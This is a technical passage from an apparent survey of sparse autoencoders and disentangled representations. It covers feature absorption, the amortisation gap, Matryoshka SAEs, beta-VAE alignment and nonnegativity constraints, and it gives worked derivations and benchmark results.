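| Every input is a sum of at most $k$ factors | Depends on the data |
| Different $k$-sparse codes give different inputs | Unknown for the true factors |
| The data cover every combination of $k$ factors | No, at realistic sizes |
| The learned code is $k$-sparse | Yes with TopK; L1 sets no fixed limit |
| Reconstruction is exact | No |

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active on each input, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. There are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096, far more than the 512 million tokens in the training data. A standard TopK SAE reconstructed input vectors of length 1 with a squared error of 0.17.

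The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a code may still be unique, or nearly so, when some of them fail. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theorem to noisy data. Nelson and colleagues proved a version for SAEs that considers only the combinations of latents that occur. If these latents point in nearly perpendicular directions, their combinations are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small, then two training runs will give nearly the same decoder and codes.

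They also tested how similar two runs are in practice by matching the latents of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds. The matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. The codes were less similar. Of the latents active in either SAE for a given input, only 40 per cent were active in both. Allowing latents to be negative raised this to 63 per cent.

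Sparsity removes much, but not all, of a plain autoencoder's freedom. Even when two runs agree, a latent may not correspond to a single factor, because both runs can learn the same mixture of factors.

### Why the code must be wider than the input

The theorem allows more factors than input dimensions, which matters when the input is in superposition. In the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, no rotation of those dimensions can separate the features. To separate them, an autoencoder trained on the two dimensions needs five latents, with one decoder direction for each corner, and a sparsity constraint to stop it from copying its input.

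The pentagon also shows how sparse the features must be. If only one is active at a time, the theorem's condition holds, because no two corners lie on the same line through the centre. The condition fails if two can be active, because the two corners on either side of a third add up to 0.62 times the third. Those two features at full strength therefore produce the same input as the middle one at 62 per cent strength. A sparsity penalty favours the explanation with one feature, even when the other two produced the input.

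The condition is easier to satisfy with more dimensions. According to Hillar and Sommer, a random matrix very probably satisfies it if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. The formula for the width at which a toy network can represent all its features has the same form. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the features completely as they become so rare that hardly any two occur together, if the code is wide enough and the features' directions do not interfere positively. Its results for less sparse features are more pessimistic.

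### What a one-layer encoder cannot recover

Even when only one sparse code fits an input, an SAE may not find it, because its encoder computes the code in a single pass, whereas sparse coding searches for the best one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear step and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code. The amortisation gap is the resulting difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones.

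Suppose there are $N$ factors in $M$ dimensions, with $M < N$, and at least two factors can be active together. The proof looks at the encoder's values before the ReLU:

1. When only factor $i$ is active, with value 1, latent $i$ must receive 1. Every other latent must receive zero or less, so that the ReLU turns it off.
2. When factors $i$ and $j$ are both active, linearity means that latent $i$ receives the sum of what it gets from each factor. The sum must still be 1, so factor $j$ must contribute exactly 0.
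3. This holds for every pair, so the map from factors to latents must be the $N \times N$ identity matrix, which has rank $N$.
4. The map passes through only $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$, which is a contradiction.

O'Neill and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. It rules out exact recovery of all sparse codes, but an encoder may still be approximately right on most inputs that occur. An encoder with several layers or repeated steps can avoid this limit.

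They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 factors, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had a correlation with the factors about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder's. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 factors in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the decoder from the data, sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10 per cent better than the SAE.

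A more powerful encoder doesn't always help. Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-layer encoder with five repeated steps. On artificial data, the overlap in active latents between two runs rose from 49 per cent to almost 100. But on Pythia-160M it fell from 53 per cent to 38, although the reconstruction improved.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a similar conflict on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features were correlated, and others formed hierarchies. Their Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the lowest reconstruction error of the five designs they tested but recovered the features poorly. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse, apparently because it was exploiting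 accidental overlaps between features. The simple encoder's weakness may therefore also protect it from overfitting.

### When a specific concept absorbs a general one

Sparsity creates a different problem when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the input is $f_1 + f_2$.

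If each concept has its own latent, both latents are 1 for "short", and the L1 penalty is 2. The autoencoder can instead give the second latent the merged decoder direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This latent alone then reconstructs the input with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is 1.41. The general latent must then be 0 for "short". Encoder weights of $f_1 - f_2$ achieve this and still give it a value of 1 for other words that start with S. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the smaller penalty favours the merged latent.

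Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption. Training can reach it gradually. If the specific latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the cost is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. In Chanin and colleagues' own proof, the merged decoder vector can grow longer than 1, so the cost falls all the way to 1.

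In a test on artificial data with four features at right angles, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. In a second test, one feature, active in 5 per cent of inputs, occurred only together with another that was active in 25 per cent. The latent for the more common feature then stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present. With decoder vectors of length 1, this reduces the expected sparsity penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27.

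The rarer feature need not always imply the general one. When it occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still responded to the two together, but at 0.67 of its usual strength.

They found the same pattern in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", while a latent specific to that word was active. The second latent's decoder pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was about five times as strong as the first. Removing the part of its decoder in that direction eliminated the latent's effect on the model's answer about the first letter. The latent for "short" had therefore taken over signaling that the word starts with S, which its top examples would not reveal.

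Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. A good description of what activates a latent therefore doesn't show that the latent detects every instance of the concept. "Starts with S" may be true of nearly every word that activates a latent, yet the latent can fail to activate on an apparently arbitrary set of words that start with S. Someone who uses the latent to check whether a concept is absent could be badly misled.

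### Splitting, combining and merging concepts

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. They don't consider this splitting a problem, since both latents are easy to recognise. But if "comma", "full stop" and other specific latents cover every punctuation mark, the general punctuation latent may disappear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that the language model might use the general concept, which would then be missing from the code.

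A wide code can also combine unrelated concepts. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. With 100 latents, the SAE can have one for every combination, such as "red triangle", and the L1 penalty per object again falls from 2 to 1.41. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled an SAE's width, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts.

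Too strong a penalty can have the opposite effect and replace specific latents with a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens for $k$ active concepts from one family, such as kinds of fruit. Each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly but cost $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of each active latent. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

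$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For two concepts with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. In all 30 artificial settings Zhang and colleagues tested, the change occurred within 15 per cent of the predicted value. The penalty and the width of the code therefore help determine how general each latent is, and this level of generality may differ from the one the language model uses.

### Shrinkage and JumpReLU

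The amount by which an L1 penalty shrinks active latents is easy to calculate. Suppose the correct value of a latent is $a$, and its decoder vector has length 1. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives

$$z = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a latent that should be 1 becomes 0.9, and one that should be 0.1 or less becomes 0. The penalty weakens a latent's response and hides weak occurrences, but it doesn't change what the latent responds to.

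Gated SAEs avoid this by using one calculation for which latents are active and another for their values. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) instead gives each latent an adjustable threshold $\theta$. Its activation function, JumpReLU, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The loss then penalises the number of active latents rather than their size. Because this number changes in jumps, training uses an approximate gradient. Gao and colleagues compared several such remedies and found that they all gave better reconstructions at a given level of sparsity, with TopK the best overall.

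Measuring sparsity by the number of active latents instead of L1 doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In the example of "short", merging the concepts reduces the count from 2 to 1, a larger reduction than under L1. Most of the SAEs in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption used JumpReLU. Still, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, found that JumpReLU, TopK and the other newer designs all had less absorption than ReLU with L1.

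### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues addressed absorption by changing the reconstruction task. Their Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input several times, from nested groups of latents that each start with the first one:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. This resembles nested dropout, but the code is sparse and the groups can have fixed sizes. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest group had 2,048 latents and the largest had all 65,536.

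Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent is off for the word "short", the smallest group represents neither concept, and its squared error on that word is 2. If the latent is on, the error is 1. Leaving it off therefore now adds 1 to the error, which outweighs the gain from sparsity unless the penalty is strong.

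Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input. Both SAEs averaged 40 active latents. The absorption rate is the share of words for which a more specific latent had replaced the latent for the word's first letter, even though a classifier could recognise that letter from the model's activations.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
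|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single kind of concept, the first letters of words. Matryoshka SAEs also did better on two tests of how well latents isolate a concept. These results are weaker evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed that scores on both tests can get worse as an SAE is trained for longer. That paper did not cover the absorption rate.

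On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best, despite their poorer reconstructions. Their F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations in which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and squared error then rewards latents that mix correlated features.

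*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into training by linking general latents to specific ones and constraining both when they are active and what they reconstruct. The resulting SAE learned these pairs of latents considerably better than existing designs. But the method relies on concepts forming a tree, which suits punctuation marks better than colours and shapes that occur in every combination.

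## Other constraints that can give each latent one meaning

A sparsity penalty can mix factors that are present in every input, such as the pose and lighting of a face. Variational autoencoders can separate such factors while leaving every latent active by adding independent noise to each latent. Some autoencoders modelled on the brain can do the same by keeping latents nonnegative and penalising their squared values.

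### Independent noise on each latent

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The $\beta$-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the penalty:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

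A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 has no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the input. The penalty grows as the mean moves away from 0 and as the noise shrinks, making the latent more precise. With $\beta = 1$, the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder, apart from a constant that scales the reconstruction error.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment of these codes to the shape of the noise. If the encoder could correlate the noise between latents, rotating the code and its noise together and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the loss unchanged. But the encoder draws the noise for each latent separately, so it can't produce the noise that a rotated code would need. The alignment is "by accident" because designers probably chose separate noise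 for ease of computation.

In one of their examples, a decoder turns two latents, $x$ and $y$, into the outputs $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Noise in the latents then adds an average squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2,$$

where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared weights of each latent. For small variances, the penalty on precision depends almost entirely on the product $\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2$. Suppose this product is 0.0001. The cheapest way to divide it gives $x$ a variance of about 0.002 and $y$ a variance of about 0.04, and the added error is 0.245. If the code is turned by 45 degrees, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the added error is at least 0.524. Both latents now matter about equally, so making one more precise than the other saves little.

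In general, the lowest added error rises with the product of the lengths of the decoder's weight vectors, one vector per latent. Among all rotations of a code, this product is smallest when the vectors are perpendicular. The vectors in the example are nearly perpendicular, and rotating the code slightly further would reduce the error to 0.23. Unlike independent noise on the latents, noise on the input, as in a denoising autoencoder, leaves a linear code free to rotate.

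Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version for nonlinear decoders, in which small changes in different latents should move the output in perpendicular directions. The proof holds the reconstruction from the means fixed and treats the decoder as linear over the range of the noise. It also assumes that each latent is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores. In their $\beta$-VAEs, the penalty calculated under this last assumption stayed within 3 per cent of its true value for at least 90 per cent of training. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) independently derived the same preference for perpendicular effects, and added that other restrictions on the noise would favour other relationships between the latents' effects.

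### When perpendicular directions match the factors

A variational autoencoder in effect performs PCA around each input, so it separates factors best when they change the input in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a small shape in an image. Moving the shape usually affects more pixels than resizing it, so position and size can end up in different latents.

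As with PCA, a rotation can mix two factors with equally strong, perpendicular effects without raising the loss. An object's horizontal and vertical positions probably come close to meeting this condition, as do the positions of several similar objects. On images of three dots, *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) found that a $\beta$-VAE did not put the movements of individual dots into separate latents. Adding an L1 penalty on how strongly each latent affects each pixel separated them, though the evidence was a visual comparison. This penalty also encourages sparsity, but in the latents' effects, so all the latents can still be active for every image.

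The code can also consistently follow the wrong directions. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) attributes much of these models' success to datasets in which the local principal components happen to match the factors people chose. If the data have a different local structure, the model may follow that instead. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) cites a proof that perpendicular effects are not enough to identify the factors of a nonlinear process. These findings are consistent with the impossibility theorem for unsupervised learning, because the noise is an inductive bias that suits only some data.

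Rolínek and colleagues tested the role of the noise by comparing three kinds of autoencoder, including a plain one. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how much more information the best latent carries about each factor than the second best. They therefore also fall when two latents encode the same factor, even if neither encodes any other.

| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
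|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two factors, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Images of simple shapes | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Allowing correlated noise lets the latent code rotate freely again, and it removed almost all of the $\beta$-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder. On the linear data, the plain autoencoder's scores also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.01 for the $\beta$-VAE, as expected if its rotation is arbitrary. The low scores on images show that the effect can be limited on more complicated data.

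### Is switching off latents a kind of sparsity?

A variational autoencoder's code is arguably sparse, since it usually leaves some latents as pure noise, but Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* how this differs from the sparsity of an SAE. An SAE switches off a latent by setting it to zero, so the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction even if its decoder weights are nonzero. A variational autoencoder fills the latent with noise instead, and the decoder sets the latent's weights to zero to keep that noise out of the reconstruction. This makes the latent useless for every other input as well. The same latents therefore tend to be off for all inputs, while in an SAE the active set changes from one input to the next.

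Lu and colleagues showed this with points on three flat 4-dimensional surfaces in a 40-dimensional space. The ideal code uses 4 latents for each surface. A variational autoencoder used 13 latents for all three surfaces, close to the 12 they need together. Three kinds of SAE used 7 to 11 per surface. Even a TopK SAE with $k = 4$ did not use the same four latents for every point on a surface.

They also designed a hybrid, VAEase, which multiplies each latent by $1 - \sigma_j$ before it enters the decoder. A pure-noise latent has $\sigma_j \approx 1$ and becomes nearly zero, so the decoder can keep its weights on that latent for inputs where the latent is precise. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents on the three surfaces. Lu and colleagues proved that at VAEase's best solutions the number of active latents matches the dimension of each surface, if the code is wide enough for all the surfaces together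 and the decoder's noise level approaches zero. They also proved that an ordinary variational autoencoder can't do this for every such dataset.

On activations from a Pythia language model, the variational autoencoder used an average of 88 latents per input, a TopK SAE used 30, and VAEase used about 22 and had the lowest reconstruction error of the models tested. Lu and colleagues assume that a code with fewer active latents is easier to explain, but they did not examine what the latents meant.

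Switching off the same latents for every input is equivalent to narrowing the bottleneck, so it cannot by itself give the remaining latents separate meanings. If a code has ten latents and the data have two factors, turning off eight leaves two latents that could still mix the factors in any proportion. Only the preference for perpendicular effects discourages this mixing, and it applies to latents that are active for every input. An aligned variational autoencoder is therefore an example of a readable dense code.

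### Latents that can't be negative

In Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, the constraints come from neuroscience. A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and firing uses energy, which the paper measures as the average sum of squared latents, $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$. Suppose the code is a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset,

$$z = Ms + b,$$

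where the factors $s_k$ are independent, with mean 0, variance $v$ and values from $-a$ to $a$. The latents must never be negative, and their variances must add up to a fixed amount $C$, since otherwise the cheapest code would be zero for every input. Theorem 1 of the paper states that in every code with the lowest energy, each latent follows at most one factor.

The proof first finds the smallest offset that keeps each latent from going negative. Because the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, so latent $j$ needs an offset of $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. With these offsets, the energy is

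$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{v}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k \neq l}|M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}| .$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second adds a penalty for each pair of factors that share a latent, and it is zero only when no latent mixes factors.

For two factors spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the aligned code is $z_1 = s_1 + 1$ and $z_2 = s_2 + 1$. Each latent contributes a variance of $1/3$ and a squared offset of 1, so the energy is $8/3$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives latents such as $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, whose lowest value is $-\sqrt{2}$, so each latent needs an offset of $\sqrt{2}$. The variances stay the same but the squared offsets double, so the energy rises to $14/3$.

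An L1 penalty favoured the rotated code for these same factors. The table compares the two penalties with and without the ban on negative values.

| Penalty and range of latents | Aligned | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, negative values allowed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| L1, negative values allowed | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Squares, no negative values | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| L1, no negative values | 2.00 | 2.83 |

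Both penalties are lower for the aligned code because negative values are not allowed. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) also note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a squared penalty alone does not stop the code from rotating.

A code that follows only colour and ignores position also satisfies Theorem 1, so Theorem 2 requires the code to reconstruct the data. The encoder receives a mixture $x = Ds$, and a linear decoder must recover $x$ exactly, with a fixed sum of squared decoder weights. If the factors move the data in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts, the codes with the lowest energy are aligned and represent every factor. PCA and the noise of a variational autoencoder do not determine the rotation in this case. Whittington and colleagues show that this condition on the factors nearly holds for random mixtures with many observed variables and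 few factors.

### A correction to the theory

The published version of Theorem 2 did not require the code to be linear in the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed an error in the proof, and a corrected version of the paper from 2026 shows that the theorem is false without this requirement. The counterexample again uses two factors spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. Let

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

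and let the four latents be $\max(u, 0)$, $\max(-u, 0)$, $\max(v, 0)$ and $\max(-v, 0)$. Subtracting the second latent from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$, so a linear decoder can recover everything. None of the latents needs an offset. The energy is $2/3$, half that of the best linear code with the same sum of squared decoder weights, and yet every latent depends on both factors.

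The corrected paper also proves that no nonnegative code with decoder weights of this size can have lower energy. But the aligned version, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ in place of $u$ and $v$, also has an energy of $2/3$, as does every rotation in between. Low energy therefore no longer determines the axes once the encoder can split a quantity into positive and negative parts, which a single ReLU layer can do. An L1 penalty would favour the mixed version, which has a penalty of 0.94 compared with 1.00 for the aligned one. The theorem therefore explains codes that are linear in the factors, while the evidence for nonlinear codes comes from experiments.

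### What happened in training

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with penalties on negative latents, squared activity and squared weights. The weight penalty keeps a network from reducing the activity penalty just by scaling down its latents. Their modularity score works much like InfoM.

The linear autoencoders had ten latents and received 50 observed variables mixed from six independent factors. Latents represented single factors only when all the constraints were applied. The same was true of deep autoencoders trained on nonlinear mixtures. In both cases, autoencoders with none of the constraints produced latents that combined several factors.

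Ten latents are too few to give each of six factors a positive and a negative half, so these autoencoders could not have used the code from the counterexample for every factor. Deep ReLU networks trained on labels had enough units to do so, with about 180 per layer. Their units still specialised in all layers when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only in the later layers when each input value was cubed first. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the early layers have to undo the cubing and so can't be linear in the factors.

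Replacing these constraints with an L1 penalty on activity, at several strengths, did not separate the factors in the linear network. This agrees with the calculation in the table, since the factors were spread evenly over a range and present in every input. When autoencoders were trained on six categories, only one of which applied to each input, the L1 penalty did separate the categories, as did nonnegativity with low energy. So the two kinds of constraint give similar results on sparse data but not on dense data.

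Variational autoencoders already penalise the squares of the means, so Whittington and colleagues added only a ReLU on the means and a penalty on the decoder's weights. On images of coloured objects in a room, stronger weight penalties improved axis alignment, and scores were generally higher than those of $\beta$-VAEs. Reconstruction stayed accurate. Adding the ReLU without the weight penalty also improved $\beta$-VAEs.

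They found a similar division of labour in a simulation of navigation. The network learned a code for each of 256 locations in a small world, from which it had to predict the location, whether an object was there, and the best move towards the nearest object. When the objects were in different places in each world, some latents kept the same spatial pattern across worlds, while others were active at a particular distance and direction from an object. Without a ReLU, the latents did not divide in this way. When the objects stayed in the same places throughout training, the spatial patterns became distorted around them. The original explanation was that location and objects were no longer statistically independent, but independence turned out to be a stricter condition than necessary.

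### Which combinations of factors occur

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), whether factors get separate latents depends on whether they can take their extreme values together. In the earlier example, the pictures show objects that are red ($s_1 = 1$) or blue ($s_1 = -1$), on the left ($s_2 = 1$) or the right ($s_2 = -1$). A mixed latent that follows $s_1 + s_2$ reaches $-2$ for a blue object on the right, so it needs an offset of 2 to stay nonnegative. With all four pictures equally common, its energy is 6. Two separate latents of the same strength have an energy of 2 each, for a lower total of 4.

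If every picture of a blue object on the right is removed, the lowest value of $s_1 + s_2$ becomes 0, so the mixed latent needs no offset and its energy falls to $4/3$. Separate latents for colour and position have a combined energy of $8/3$, even if each points in its lower-energy direction, so mixing becomes the better choice.

The general condition covers any finite dataset and an autoencoder that encodes and reconstructs the factors linearly, with more latents than factors. Let $\bar{s}_j$ be factor $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code is aligned if and only if, for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more factors,

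$$\left(\min_i\, w^\top \bar{s}^{(i)}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_k \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\right)^2 .$$

Here $i$ runs over the examples, and the angle brackets denote an average over them. The left side is the energy of a mixed latent, and the right side is the energy of separate latents with the same weights, after removing the terms they share. The strength of the weight penalty appears on neither side.

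The condition also has a geometric form. The factors' lowest values and correlations define an ellipse, and the best code is aligned if and only if this ellipse fits inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band would make around the points. For two uncorrelated factors between $-1$ and $1$, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If the data fill the whole square, their convex hull contains the circle. The corners are 1.41 from the centre, so trimming them slightly would not change the best code, but if the trimming cut into the circle, the best code would mix the factors.

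Factors can therefore be strongly correlated and still get separate latents if every extreme combination occurs. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point exposed part of the ellipse and changed the best code from aligned to mixed. They also generated many other datasets and computed the best code for each. The condition correctly predicted which codes would be aligned, but a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

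### Tests in nonlinear networks

The theory covers only linear autoencoders, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether missing corners also mattered in other networks. In one task, an image had a single bright pixel, and a network had to report which of nine regions contained it and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data mixed the two factors within single units. Correlating the factors to make them equally dependent, while keeping the extreme combinations, caused less mixing. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing.

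A nonlinear autoencoder trained on the factors themselves gave the same pattern. So did an autoencoder with quantised latents, each limited to a small set of values, on realistic images. Its latents can be negative, which suggests that extreme combinations matter under more than one constraint.

Recurrent networks, which pass a code from each time step to the next, are a less obvious example. Suppose the factors are two waves, one at twice the frequency of the other. When $\cos\theta$ is $-1$, $\cos 2\theta$ is $1$, so the two never reach $-1$ together. As the theory predicts, both linear and ReLU networks mixed two waves when one frequency was a whole multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational.

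The theory also gives a better account of navigation. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in others it could be anywhere. The networks kept separate latents for position and displacement even when most rooms had fixed rewards and the two quantities were therefore far from independent. They mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards, because some combinations of position and displacement then never occurred.

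A researcher can also mistake a latent that encodes one factor for one that mixes several. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each latent followed one object. Someone who knew about only two of the objects would find latents that seemed to respond to both but actually followed the third. The same problem applies to any measure of modularity based on an incomplete list of factors.

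### Where these constraints stop working

The exact theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives a single rare example as much influence as a common one. In a test with four combinations, one making up only 1 per cent of the data, the code was aligned when reconstruction errors were heavily penalised. When the penalty was smaller, the network reconstructed the rare combination poorly and mixed the factors. A combination therefore has to be common enough, or its errors penalised heavily enough, to keep two factors separate.

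When one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", the first never occurs without the second. Suppose "starts with S" applies to 25 per cent of inputs and "short" to 5 per cent. Two separate latents that switch between 0 and 1 have an energy of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. If the general latent switches off for "short", the energy falls to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. This case does not meet Dorrell and colleagues' condition, so the best code under nonnegativity and low energy will mix the two concepts to some degree. Feature absorption in SAEs has the same form, and replacing the sparsity penalty with an energy penalty would not remove the incentive for it.

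The choice of energy measure also matters somewhat. Dorrell and colleagues showed that if all extreme combinations occur, splitting a mixed latent into separate ones lowers the energy when it is measured with squares or any higher power. With an L1 penalty, they could guarantee only that splitting doesn't raise the energy, so some mixed codes might do equally well.

Superposition is a more serious obstacle. Theorem 2 requires every factor to have its own perpendicular direction in the data, so there can't be more factors than input dimensions. Neither nonnegativity nor low energy can give each of the five features stored as a pentagon its own latent in a linear code. If language models store more concepts than they have dimensions, these theorems don't apply to their activations.

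## Plain and sparse codes tested on data with known factors

Hsu and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder with more constrained ones on four image datasets with known factors. Shapes3D shows an object in a simple coloured room, MPI3D a real robot arm, Isaac3D a simulated one, and Falcor3D a single scene under changing light and camera positions. Each dataset has one image for every combination of factor values, from 233,280 images in Falcor3D to 737,280 in Isaac3D. The factors are therefore independent and all their extreme combinations occur, which should make it easier for an autoencoder to give each factor its own latent.

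Every code had twice as many latents as its dataset had factors, which meant 12 to 18 latents. All the methods used the same encoder and decoder, trained on a whole dataset, and were scored on 10,000 random images from it. For each method and dataset, Hsu and colleagues tried several values of one setting with two random seeds, then trained the best version with five more seeds. For the plain autoencoder, this setting was weight decay. They kept only autoencoders that reconstructed the images almost perfectly. The table gives modularity first and explicitness second.

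| Data | Factors | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | Quantised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 6 | 0.41 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.37 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Falcor3D | 7 | 0.39 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Isaac3D | 9 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.40 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.84 |

The 95 per cent margins of error for the individual datasets are at most 0.05. On average, the plain code was as explicit as the β-VAE's and nearly as explicit as the quantised one, but it was much less modular than either because it mixes the factors across its latents.

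The contrast is clearest on Shapes3D. A linear readout recovered the factors almost perfectly from the plain code, but only about half of the average latent's information about the factors was about its main factor, compared with 96 per cent in the quantised code. These shares come from undoing the rescaling in the modularity score.

One would expect these results from a rotated code, since the plain autoencoder had a linear step on either side of its latents. Hsu and colleagues also predicted the factors with random forests, which are collections of decision trees that split the data on one latent at a time. On Shapes3D, the forests were right 82 per cent of the time with the plain code and 99 per cent with the β-VAE's, although a linear readout did almost equally well with both. This difference also fits a rotated code, because a tree, unlike a linear readout, needs many splits to undo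 a rotation.

### Rounding each latent to a short list of values

The quantised autoencoder limits each latent to a short list of values. The encoder first computes an ordinary number for latent $j$, and the nearest value in the list $V_j$ then replaces it:

$$z_j = \underset{v \in V_j}{\arg\min}\; |f(x)_j - v| .$$

Each latent has its own list of ten values, which training adjusts. Because rounding to these values works in jumps, training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if no rounding had taken place. Two small extra loss terms keep the listed values and the encoder's outputs close together. Hsu and colleagues combined this with unusually strong weight decay.

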